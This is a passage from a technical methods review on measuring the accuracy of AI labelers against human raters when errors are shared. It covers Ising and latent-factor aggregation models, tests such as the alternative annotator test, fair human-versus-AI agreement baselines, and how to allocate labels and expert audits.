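Most of this evidence concerns errors that AI labelers share with each other. Much less is known about errors they share with human raters, which matter most when human labels are the reference.

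### Models with a term for shared errors

Statisticians can add shared errors to the Dawid-Skene model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a formula that physicists use for neighboring magnets:

P(labels | true label) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here Jⱼ is 1 if party j chooses the first output and 0 if it chooses the second. The term hⱼ, which depends on the true label, sets how readily party j chooses the first output. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if parties j and k tend to choose the first output together. With a coupling of 0.4, one party's choice of the first output multiplies the other's odds of choosing it by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If every coupling is zero, the model reduces to Dawid-Skene.

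The simpler version uses the same couplings whichever output is better and still produces a weighted vote. The more flexible version uses separate couplings depending on which output is better, so two matching votes can provide information that neither provides alone.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an invented example in which the independence assumption fails badly. Two of three labelers usually vote together, and the third usually votes differently. For one pattern of votes, the independence model gives a label a 97% probability when the correct probability is 4%, even though it uses the correct error rates for each labeler. The example is extreme because the two linked labelers are usually wrong and this pattern occurs on only about one item in 400.

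The researchers also used ten AI labelers on three real tasks. In the summarization task, the labelers judged whether a summary of a news article was correct, and about half of the summaries contained planted factual errors.

| Method | Summaries | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.1% | 80.4% | 69.5% |
| Weighted vote, errors independent | 73.7% | 82.0% | 69.4% |
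| Ising, same couplings for both labels | 80.6% | 89.9% | 78.0% |
| Ising, separate couplings | 80.1% | 91.2% | 79.2% |

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that better ways of combining votes cannot overcome correlated errors, but Kohli did not test Ising models, and the two studies used different tasks. A low number of effective votes limits what averaging can achieve, but a method that learns from the pattern of correlations might still do better.

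The models need more parties than a small validation study usually has. With one coupling per pair of parties, four parties give 15 unknowns and 15 independent counts, which leaves none for checking the fit, so at least five parties are needed. The couplings must also be the same for every comparison, although a cue may be present in some comparisons and absent from others.

Latent-factor models instead trace shared errors to an unobserved feature of each comparison, z, such as how much more fluent the first output is:

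P(party j chooses the first output) = σ(aⱼy + bⱼ + λⱼz)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the item response models, y is 1 if the first output is better and 0 otherwise, and λⱼ measures how strongly the feature sways party j. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if these effects are weak, the model is close to an Ising model in which each coupling is the product of two parties' λ values. A rater with a λ of 0.5 and an AI labeler with a λ of 0.8 have a coupling of about 0.4.

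The factor model needs one number per party instead of one per pair, but it assumes that z is unrelated to which output is better. That assumption is doubtful for fluency, because Hu and colleagues found that fluent summaries also tended to have fewer invented facts. Obvious and misleading comparisons can also produce identical labels, so neither kind of model can distinguish them without outside information.

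### Adjusting for a visible cause

If researchers can observe what causes the shared errors, they can include that cause in the model. Suppose three parties are each right 90% of the time when the longer summary is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is better. If the two cases are equally common, each party's accuracy is 75%. Any two of them agree on 67% of comparisons, so the three-party formula overestimates their accuracy at 79%.

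A full confusion matrix for each rater and AI labeler solves the problem, as it does for a shared position bias. Once researchers relabel the outputs as "longer" and "shorter", the Dawid-Skene model can recover the correct 90% and 60%. If the bias grows with the difference in length, they can fit the model separately to pairs with small and large differences.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) generalizes this idea. Its method assumes that labels are independent once the true label and a set of observed features are known. The features can include length, writing style, or how much a separate group of AI labelers disagreed. The method fails if the features leave out an important cause of shared mistakes, such as a misleading fact that nobody noticed.

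They tested the method on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, using labels from three AI models to estimate how accusations of local wrongdoing relate to whether officials report a complaint to their superiors. The estimate was −1.04 with expert labels and −0.84 with the method, which didn't use the expert labels. Estimates based on a single model's labels ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. When the researchers resampled the data, the method's 95% intervals contained the expert-based estimate 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for the single models. Adjusting for observed features helped a lot, but the intervals were still too narrow.

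Egami and Shin also suggest treating similar labelers as one group. Two GPT models could form one group, two Claude models another, and human raters a third. Errors can then be correlated within a group, as long as they are independent between groups. Kohli's results suggest that grouping AI models by company is a weak safeguard against errors shared between groups, so the human group is probably the most valuable, even if its members are less accurate. For their errors to be independent, human raters must choose without seeing the AI labels.

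### Asking the same labeler again

An AI labeler can give different answers to the same question, so developers sometimes ask it several times and take the majority answer. This removes some random variation, but not mistakes that the labeler repeats. A labeler that always picks the longer summary will give the same label ten times, and all ten will be wrong if the shorter one is better.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured this with seven AI models that judged each answer ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeats ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten repeats provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments.

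Estimates from a model that assumes independent repeats can be badly wrong. Suppose a labeler approves 30% of wrong answers and judges each answer ten times. If its repeats were independent, a typical wrong answer would get about three approvals. If it always repeats itself, 30% of wrong answers get ten approvals and the rest get none. Under the independence model, such all-or-nothing counts imply that the labeler almost never errs. The independence model underestimated the labelers' total error rate, the sum of their two error rates, in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and test set.

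The paper's alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own chance of approval, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The average chance is the false acceptance rate for wrong answers and the correct acceptance rate for right ones. One extra parameter describes how strongly repeats are correlated, and estimating it generally takes at least five repeats per answer. On the balanced test set, the model's 95% intervals contained the false acceptance rate about 90% of the time, while the independence model's intervals never did.

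The beta-binomial model still requires the labeler to be better than chance, and it does poorly when repeats are nearly identical, because such repeats contain little more information than a single judgment. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9, it underestimated that rate by 19 percentage points after ten repeats, compared with 22 for the independence model.

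Standard reliability statistics don't solve this problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct labels were known. The AI labels were wrong on 4.7% of items. KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, was still almost the same for the AI labels (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

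In simulations with that error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Repeated mistakes can raise the coefficient, which would have averaged 0.47 instead of 0.52 if Claude's errors had been scattered at random. Zhu concludes that asking a labeler the same question again measures the randomness of its output and varying the instructions measures its sensitivity to wording, but that measuring its accuracy requires correct labels.

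### Testing for shared errors and reporting a range

Researchers can look for shared errors in four steps.

1. Compare how often two parties err together with how often they would if their errors were independent. Suppose two labelers each get 40 of 200 known pairs wrong. Independence predicts that they will both be wrong on 8. If they are both wrong on 24, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Without known answers, researchers with at least four parties can compare each pair's agreement with the fitted model's prediction. Egami and Shin warn that passing such a test does not prove independence, especially with a small sample.

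2. Plant pairs with a known answer and a misleading cue. Researchers could take accurate summaries and add one false fact to a copy of each. In half of the pairs they make the false version longer and more polished, and in the other half the accurate one. If people and AI labelers both do much worse when the false version is longer, they share a bias. Adding filler can make a summary worse as well as longer, as *Judging the Judges* acknowledges, so it is worth creating some of the differences by shortening the other version instead. The researchers also need to know how common the cue is in real data. If all three parties fail on half of the planted pairs, and a fifth of real pairs contain a similar cue, the shared error rate is roughly 10%.

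3. Add a party with different failings, such as people who check each claim against the post and ignore style. Suppose these checkers choose correctly 80% of the time and do not fall for the cue. If errors in the 1,000-comparison example are independent, the checkers will agree with the other three parties on 80% of the unanimous comparisons, and with the majority on 71% of the rest. If a cue misleads all three parties on 100 comparisons, both figures will be 70%. A checker who agrees no more with unanimous verdicts than with split ones is therefore a warning sign, unless the unanimous comparisons are unusually hard to check.

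4. Calculate accuracy for a range of shared error rates. For each rate, subtract the assumed shared errors from the unanimous comparisons, apply the three-party formula to the rest, and multiply the resulting accuracies by the share of comparisons that remain.

For the 1,000 comparisons, this gives the following results if the shared errors affect all three parties.

| Assumed shared error rate | Each rater's accuracy | AI labeler's accuracy |
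|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 91% |
| 5% | 76% | 86% |
| 10% | 71% | 81% |
| 15% | 66% | 77% |
| 20% | 60% | 72% |

The labels alone rule out only shared error rates above 36%, so researchers need the planted pairs or other known answers to justify a narrower range. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) takes a similar approach, but instead of choosing a rate, it lists every set of accuracies logically consistent with the observed labels, including those with correlated errors.

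The range should also cover cases where only some of the labelers, human or AI, share mistakes. In this table, the AI labeler stays about ten points more accurate than the raters because the cue misleads everyone equally. If the AI labeler instead shares its mistakes with one rater at a time, the raters can be more accurate than it is. If only the raters share mistakes, the AI labeler's accuracy could be as high as 99%.

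## Comparing an AI labeler with a human rater on equal terms

A developer with three raters may only want to know whether an AI labeler could do the work of a fourth. This is a narrower question than how accurate the AI labeler is, and the developer can answer it without knowing any true labels, by comparing how closely the AI labeler and a typical rater each agree with the rest of the panel. Many published comparisons of this kind are unfair.

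### Why the usual comparison favors the AI labeler

Researchers often score the AI labeler against a pooled label but score the raters against each other. Pooling removes some of the raters' mistakes, so a pooled label is easier to match than a single rater's label.

Suppose four raters are each right on 80% of comparisons and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. The majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, so the fourth rater agrees with that vote more often than with any one of the three.

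| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A rater with another rater | 68% |
| A rater with the majority of the other three | 74% |
| An AI labeler that is right 80% of the time, with the same majority | 74% |
| An AI labeler that is right 75% of the time, with the same majority | 70% |

The usual comparison is between the AI labeler's 74% and the raters' 68%, so an AI labeler that is exactly as good as a rater seems six points better. Even an AI labeler that is right only 75% of the time seems better than a rater.

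The opposite mistake is to score a rater against a majority that includes their own vote. In a panel of three, each of these raters would match the majority 84% of the time, partly because their own vote counts toward it. An equally good AI labeler, which has no vote in the panel, would seem ten points worse.

### Two fair comparisons

Researchers can hold out each rater in turn, pool the other raters' labels, and score both the held-out rater and the AI labeler against the pooled label. They then average the results. In the example, this gives 74% for the raters and either 74% or 70% for the AI labeler, which ranks them correctly.

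Researchers can also avoid pooling by treating the AI labeler as an extra rater. They calculate its average agreement with individual raters and compare that with the average agreement between pairs of raters. The AI labeler that is right 80% of the time then scores 68%, the same as the raters, and the weaker one scores 65%.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses the second method with three raters and measures how unusual the AI labeler is:

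z = (κ_AI − average κ of the raters) / standard deviation of the raters' κ

In one of its illustrations, an AI labeler consistently gives scores 0.3 points lower than people do. The labeler's scores correlate with theirs at 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45 and its z is −15.2. The human average was 0.801, so this z implies a standard deviation of about 0.02. With raters that similar, even a labeler with a kappa of 0.75 would be more than two standard deviations below average. It is therefore best to report a z-score based on three raters next to the plain difference in kappa.

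*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also treats AI models as extra raters. Three doctoral students and 13 models used the same written instructions to classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and the students did not discuss difficult cases. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the students. The researchers conclude that a human label should not automatically take precedence when a person and a model differ. However, GPT-5.5 helped draft the instructions, which may have made them easier for AI models to follow.

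### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison still needs a rule for deciding whether the AI labeler is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes the following one.

1. At least three raters and the AI labeler judge the same random sample of items.

2. Researchers hold out one rater. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining raters match the held-out rater's label and what share match the AI label.

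3. They count how often the AI labeler does at least as well as the held-out rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the AI labeler. Ties count for both. The resulting shares are called advantage probabilities.

4. They subtract the AI labeler's advantage probability from the rater's to get d, and test whether d is clearly below an allowance, ε:

   t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the AI labeler.

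5. They repeat this for every rater, correct for having run several tests, and pass the AI labeler if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 items the held-out rater does better on 20, the AI labeler does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the advantage probabilities are 85% for the rater and 80% for the AI labeler, so d is 0.05, and s is 0.59. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −2.5 and the AI labeler wins, even though the rater did better on more items. With an allowance of 0.1, t is only −0.8 and the AI labeler does not win.

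Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger allowance when replacing the human raters would save more money: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Because the allowance can decide the result, it is best to choose it before seeing the labels.

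The test needs at least 30 items. With an allowance of 0.2, 50 to 100 items are usually enough, while an allowance of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. Two-way preference labels may need more. When one of three raters is set aside and the other two disagree, any choice matches exactly one of them, so the comparison is always a tie.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With basic instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. Two models passed on a ninth, SummEval, once the instructions included four examples with human scores. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset of preference labels. Most of its comparisons had just two raters, so holding one out left a single person's label as the reference. The MT-Bench result is therefore weak evidence about preference labels in general.

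On SummEval, a poor labeler also passed the test. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and a small Mistral model passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

### When different raters judge different comparisons

The alternative annotator test needs each rater to judge many items, so it cannot be used when hundreds of people each judge only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one human label per item with the AI label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls.

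They draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, swap one label per item for the AI labeler's, and calculate alpha again. After 300 such draws, the AI labeler passes if alpha almost never falls by more than a margin. For a panel of three, the margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so the margin was 0.04. Swapping in labels from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha to 0.54, too large a drop to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised it to 0.65.

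Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The AI labelers passed in 35% of cases with one standard set of instructions and in 47% with the best instructions for each model. Whether a labeler passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. A labeler can also pass against the whole panel but fit some raters poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all raters together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

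The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a labeler that answers at random can pass the test if people barely agree. In simulations this happened only when the human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Known labels in one dataset, of small photographs, made it possible to check whether passing was related to accuracy. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people rarely misidentify such photographs, so the panel's shared view was nearly always correct. A panel's shared view may be correct less often for preference labels.

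### Separating disputed items from clear ones

An overall agreement rate combines items on which all the raters agree with items on which they disagree. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting agreement separately for the two groups. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for Claude 3 Sonnet on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Five people labeled each item.

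| Raters who chose the most common label | Share of items | Raters with each other | AI labeler with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the AI labeler seems slightly better than a person, but its lead comes entirely from items on which people disagreed. When all five people chose the same label, the AI chose a different one 11% of the time.

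Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference labels from MT-Bench. When GPT-4 compared answers from two chatbots, it matched the human majority on 16 of 21 disputed pairs but only 8 of 14 unanimous ones. These samples are tiny, but an overall rate would have hidden the failures on unanimous pairs, which matter most.

One paper concludes that disagreement among people makes AI labelers falsely appear to match the human majority. In its simulations, even a random labeler could seem better than people on disputed items. If two raters disagree on a two-way choice, their agreement with each other is zero, but a coin toss always matches one of them.

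### Why an outsider does better on disputed items

The same pattern appears even if the labeler is a person who is as accurate as each rater on the panel. Suppose a panel of three raters and a fourth person outside it judge the same 1,000 comparisons, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Panel's labels | Comparisons | Two panel raters agree | Outsider agrees with a panel rater |
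|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 520 | 100% | 79% |
| Two against one | 480 | 33% | 56% |
| All comparisons | 1,000 | 68% | 68% |

The outsider seems 23 points better than the panel on disputed comparisons and 21 points worse on unanimous ones, although they are equally skilled. We chose the disputed comparisons because the panel's labels clashed, which guarantees that the panel does badly on them. The outsider's labels played no part in that choice. For the same reason, another person could not match the panel's 100% on unanimous comparisons.

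Splitting items by how much human raters agree shows where an AI labeler differs from people, but not whether it is better or worse than a person on each group of items. Judging that requires comparing the AI with a human rater from outside the panel.

### Three benchmarks from software engineering

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, combine a fair baseline with this kind of control. They reanalyzed three datasets in which people had scored texts or code written for programmers:

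- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each scored by three raters
- 400 commit messages (notes that explain a change to a program), each scored by six
- 124 pieces of code scored for readability by nine

The AI labeler for each dataset was the one that the original study had found best. The labelers were GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

The pooled label is the median of the raters' scores. The raw gap is the raters' alpha with each other minus the AI labeler's alpha with the pooled label. The matched gap is a held-out rater's alpha with the median of the other raters' scores, minus the same AI alpha. Either gap is positive when the human alpha is higher than the AI labeler's.

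| Criterion | Raters with each other | Held-out rater with the rest | AI labeler with pooled label | Raw gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
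| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The AI labelers are worse than people on all nine criteria by the matched gap, although the readability gap could be due to chance. They seem better on the last two criteria only by the raw gap. The correction is largest for readability, where the panel was largest and pooling removed the most noise. The AI labeler's pooled label includes one more rater than the held-out rater's, which probably biases the comparison slightly in the AI labeler's favor.

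He and colleagues then looked at the half of the commit messages on which raters' scores for "why it changed" differed by two points or more. On these, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among raters. But a held-out rater's alpha with the rest of the panel was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead came from pooling the raters' scores.

To remove the effect of selecting disputed items, they split the six raters into two groups of three. One group's scores determined which messages counted as disputed, and the other group's scores provided the comparison. GPT-4's lead averaged only 0.03 across all 20 ways of choosing the first group. When they treated GPT-4 as an extra rater without splitting the panel, it kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07.

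Three raters are too few to split, so for code summaries He and colleagues put a person in the AI labeler's place. They held out one rater and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed about it. On content, GPT-4-turbo had led the raters by 0.43 on disputed summaries in both programming languages. The held-out rater led the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent advantage was therefore no greater than an ordinary rater's.

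Selecting clear items by human agreement explains only part of the AI labelers' failures on them. When unanimous commit messages were selected without using a held-out rater's labels, that rater's alpha with the other five was 0.93 for "what changed" and 0.76 for "why it changed", rather than the 1 guaranteed when all six must agree. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. But for readability, holding out the rater in the same way halved Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest items, and the remaining shortfall could be due to chance.

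Newer models did not do consistently better. The table shows each labeler's alpha with the pooled label on five of the nine criteria.

| Criterion | Held-out rater | Original AI labeler | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
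| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three newer models scored significantly below the held-out rater on all nine criteria. He and colleagues reused the instructions that the original studies had found to work best with older models, so better instructions might narrow the gap. They also tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine several judgments from GPT-5.4-mini. Both scored above the held-out rater on readability, at 0.52 and 0.46, but the differences could be due to chance. CodeVisionary also roughly matched people on conciseness, while SE-Jury's alphas for conciseness were negative.

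### Human-Ceiling Agreement

He and colleagues also propose a single score for ranking AI labelers, called Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, C is the average distance between two raters' scores, D is the average distance between the AI labeler's score and a rater's, and R is the average distance between a random score and a rater's. Random scores follow the overall frequencies of the human scores. Each item has a weight, w, equal to R − C, or zero if that is negative. The final score is

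HCA = sum of w(R − D) / sum of w(R − C)

A labeler that scores at random gets about 0, and one that is as close to the raters as they are to each other gets 1.

In their example, all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common. Three raters give one item 5, 5 and 5, so C is 0, R is 2 and the weight is 2. They give another item 4, 4 and 3, and its weight is 0.67. A third item gets 1, 3 and 5, and its weight is 0 because the raters are further apart than random scores would be. An AI labeler that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

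On commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for "what changed" and 0.87 for "why it changed", and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 and 0.76. On the conciseness of Java summaries, all three newer models scored below zero, which is worse than random. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but people agreed so little about readability that random and human scores are hard to tell apart. He and colleagues warn that a score above 1 does not mean better judgment.

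An HCA below 1 does not prove that an AI labeler is worse than a person either, because HCA gives more weight to items on which the panel happened to agree. With three raters and two equally common labels, every two-against-one comparison has a weight of zero, so only unanimous comparisons count. The human outsider in the earlier example matches the panel on 79% of the unanimous comparisons and would get an HCA of 0.58, despite being exactly as good as the raters. The problem should be smaller with larger panels. A held-out rater's HCA, calculated with weights from the other raters, would be a fairer standard than 1.

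### A more accurate labeler can fail

All of these methods measure how closely an AI labeler resembles the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on their test for categorical labels, a labeler gets the best possible result by always predicting the panel's majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

If errors are independent, this does little harm, because a more accurate labeler also agrees with the raters more often. But suppose the worse output is longer in 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and all the raters choose it. On the other 800, each rater is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

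| Labeler | Accuracy | Agreement with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| A rater | 72% | 86% |
| An AI labeler with the same weakness for length | 72% | 86% |
| An AI labeler that is always right | 100% | 72% |

The biased AI labeler looks like a perfect substitute for a human rater, while the error-free one seems much worse than a human rater. The error-free labeler would also fail the alternative annotator test with an allowance of 0.1, however many comparisons the researchers collected. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the AI labeler shares with the raters.

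A pass applies only to the panel used in the test, as Narayanan's comparison of SummEval's two panels shows. The test is also easier to pass with a weak panel, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their raters, report how often those raters agree, and use an allowance of 0.1 or less if agreement is low.

If researchers have known answers, or labels from an expert that they will treat as correct, they can use those in place of the remaining raters' labels. The alternative annotator test then compares accuracy. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of zero for claims that an AI system outperforms people. In their example, an AI system scores 70 on an exam, and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The AI system beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

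## Planning the study and correcting the results

A developer who can afford 1,000 human labels could ask one rater about each of 1,000 comparisons, or ten raters about each of 100. The first plan covers more comparisons but can't measure how often raters agree. The second measures agreement closely, but only on a small sample. The better choice depends on how the developer has defined the true label.

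### More comparisons or more raters

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested such plans with a simulator fitted to datasets in which several people had rated each item for qualities such as toxicity. It compared two simulated models, one that answered exactly as people do and one that mixed in some random answers. The study looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably show that the first model was better, and for the number of raters per item that worked best.

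| Dataset | Matching the majority | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

When the measure was how often a model matched the majority label, using more raters per item usually made the comparison between models less reliable. With 2,500 toxicity labels in total, the better model came out ahead in 86% of simulations with one rater per item, 65% with ten, and 41% with 100. The last figure is low partly because 100 raters per item leaves only 25 items, on which the two models will often tie.

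Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise that developers who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough. For matching the majority, they too recommend more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) also treat the truth as a distribution of opinions, and reach a similar conclusion for numerical scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* For many measures, they find that five to ten ratings per item are too few, and that up to 100 can be better on a fixed budget.

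These results need some caution because Pandita and colleagues could not afford to check them by collecting new labels. A plan with 1,000 labels and 120 raters per item covers only about eight comments, so it could easily miss whole topics that the simulator does not model. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, whereas an AI labeler usually gives one.

Estimating an AI labeler's accuracy from agreement rates requires at least two raters on some comparisons. The table below shows how precise the estimate is for different ways of allocating 1,000 human labels. Its figures are calculated for raters who are right 83% of the time and an AI labeler that is right 89% of the time, assuming that their errors are independent and that all comparisons are equally hard.

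| Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Standard error of the AI labeler's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 2.1 points |
| 333 | 3 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 points |

Using three raters is usually best. It sacrifices almost no precision compared with using two, and it lets the developer hold out one rater, fit a latent-truth model without the AI labeler, and check that model's fit after adding the AI labeler as a fourth labeler.

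### Margins of error with 500 comparisons

Suppose two raters and an AI labeler judge 500 comparisons. The raters agree with each other on 72%, and the AI labeler agrees with a rater on 76%. By the two-party formula, the raters are right 83% of the time and the AI labeler 89%.

The 76% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The formula multiplies that by about 1.5, so this error alone gives the AI labeler's accuracy a standard error of 2.3 points. The raters' accuracy also has a standard error of 1.5 points, which on its own would give the AI labeler's accuracy a standard error of 1.8 points.

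If the raters' accuracy came from a separate set of 500 comparisons, the combined standard error would be 2.9 points. When both figures come from the same comparisons, it is only 2.1 points because the errors partly cancel. A sample in which raters happen to make few mistakes raises both agreement rates, and the higher human rate brings the AI labeler's estimated accuracy back down. A standard error of 2.1 points puts the AI labeler's accuracy between 85% and 93%. Its six-point lead over the raters has a margin of error of almost six points, so 500 comparisons are barely enough to show that it is more accurate than they are.

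The bootstrap accounts for this cancellation automatically. The developer draws 500 comparisons at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the labels on each one together. They recalculate both agreement rates and both accuracies, then repeat the whole process, including the draw, perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing individual labels instead would break the link between the two rates. If several comparisons use the same Reddit post, the developer should draw posts instead of comparisons, because a confusing post can cause mistakes on all of its comparisons.

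A bootstrap interval accounts only for chance variation in which comparisons were sampled. If people and the AI labeler make the same mistakes, the whole interval can be shifted away from the true accuracy, so it should be reported with the range of estimates for different rates of shared error.

### A small set of expert labels

Experts are too expensive to label every comparison, but even 200 expert labels can test assumptions that no number of ordinary labels can. Experts should judge a random sample that includes comparisons on which all the ordinary raters agreed. The sample can include a larger share of disputed comparisons, as long as the final estimate weights the disputed and undisputed groups by their shares of the full dataset.

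In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, two raters and an AI labeler were unanimous on 610 and split on 390. Suppose experts judge 80 of the unanimous comparisons and find the AI labeler right on 76. They also judge 120 of the split comparisons and find it right on 90.

| Group | Share of all comparisons | Experts judge | AI labeler right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 61% | 80 | 95% |
| Split | 39% | 120 | 75% |

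A simple count gives 166 out of 200, or 83%, but that gives the harder group too much weight. The weighted accuracy is 0.61 × 95% + 0.39 × 75%, or 87%.

The most precise design gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times √(a(1 − a)), where a is the AI labeler's accuracy in that group. Nobody knows a in advance, but sampling in proportion to size is often nearly as good. In an October 2026 study of AI models checking exam answers, Choi, Kuai and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers with 200 human labels, grouping the answers by how confident GPT-5.5 was. The typical error was 2.5 points with proportional sampling, 2.4 with the ideal allocation, and 4.6 with the same number of labels for every group. Equal allocation did worse because most answers were in only a few of the groups.

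The experts in the example also overturned four of the 80 unanimous verdicts they checked. If errors were independent, only about three of the 610 unanimous verdicts would be wrong, so the experts should have overturned one at most. Four out of 80 suggests that about 30 of the 610 are wrong, although with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74. This gives the developer evidence of shared mistakes and a rough idea of how common they are. The check works only if the experts do not make the same mistakes.

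Discussion can correct experts' mistakes, but the higher agreement it produces, as among the OpenAI researchers, may also hide real differences in taste. Experts should therefore label each comparison before discussing it or seeing anyone else's label, and the developer should keep these original labels after the group settles on a final one. A more demanding check is to have two groups of experts discuss the same 50 comparisons separately. If the groups reach the same verdict on nearly all of them, discussion is probably correcting mistakes. If they agree on only three-quarters, the "expert label" depends heavily on which experts took part.

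Expert labels can also anchor a latent-truth model such as Dawid-Skene. The developer sets the true label of each expert-judged comparison to the expert label, and the algorithm estimates the rest. This rules out the mirror-image solution and ties the model's "true label" to the experts' definition.

Li uses known labels in a simpler way, to set the weight of each AI labeler's vote. A labeler that is right on c of n known comparisons gets a weight of

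log((c + 1) / (n − c + 1))

A labeler with 80 correct labels out of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. One with 3 correct out of 4 gets only 0.69, because its accuracy is less certain. A labeler with 30 correct out of 100 gets −0.83, so its vote counts in favor of the output it rejected.

In a dataset with thousands of other comparisons, 100 expert labels may hardly affect the Dawid-Skene fit. The developer should therefore hold some of these labels back and check the model's accuracy estimates against them.

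### Correcting a win rate

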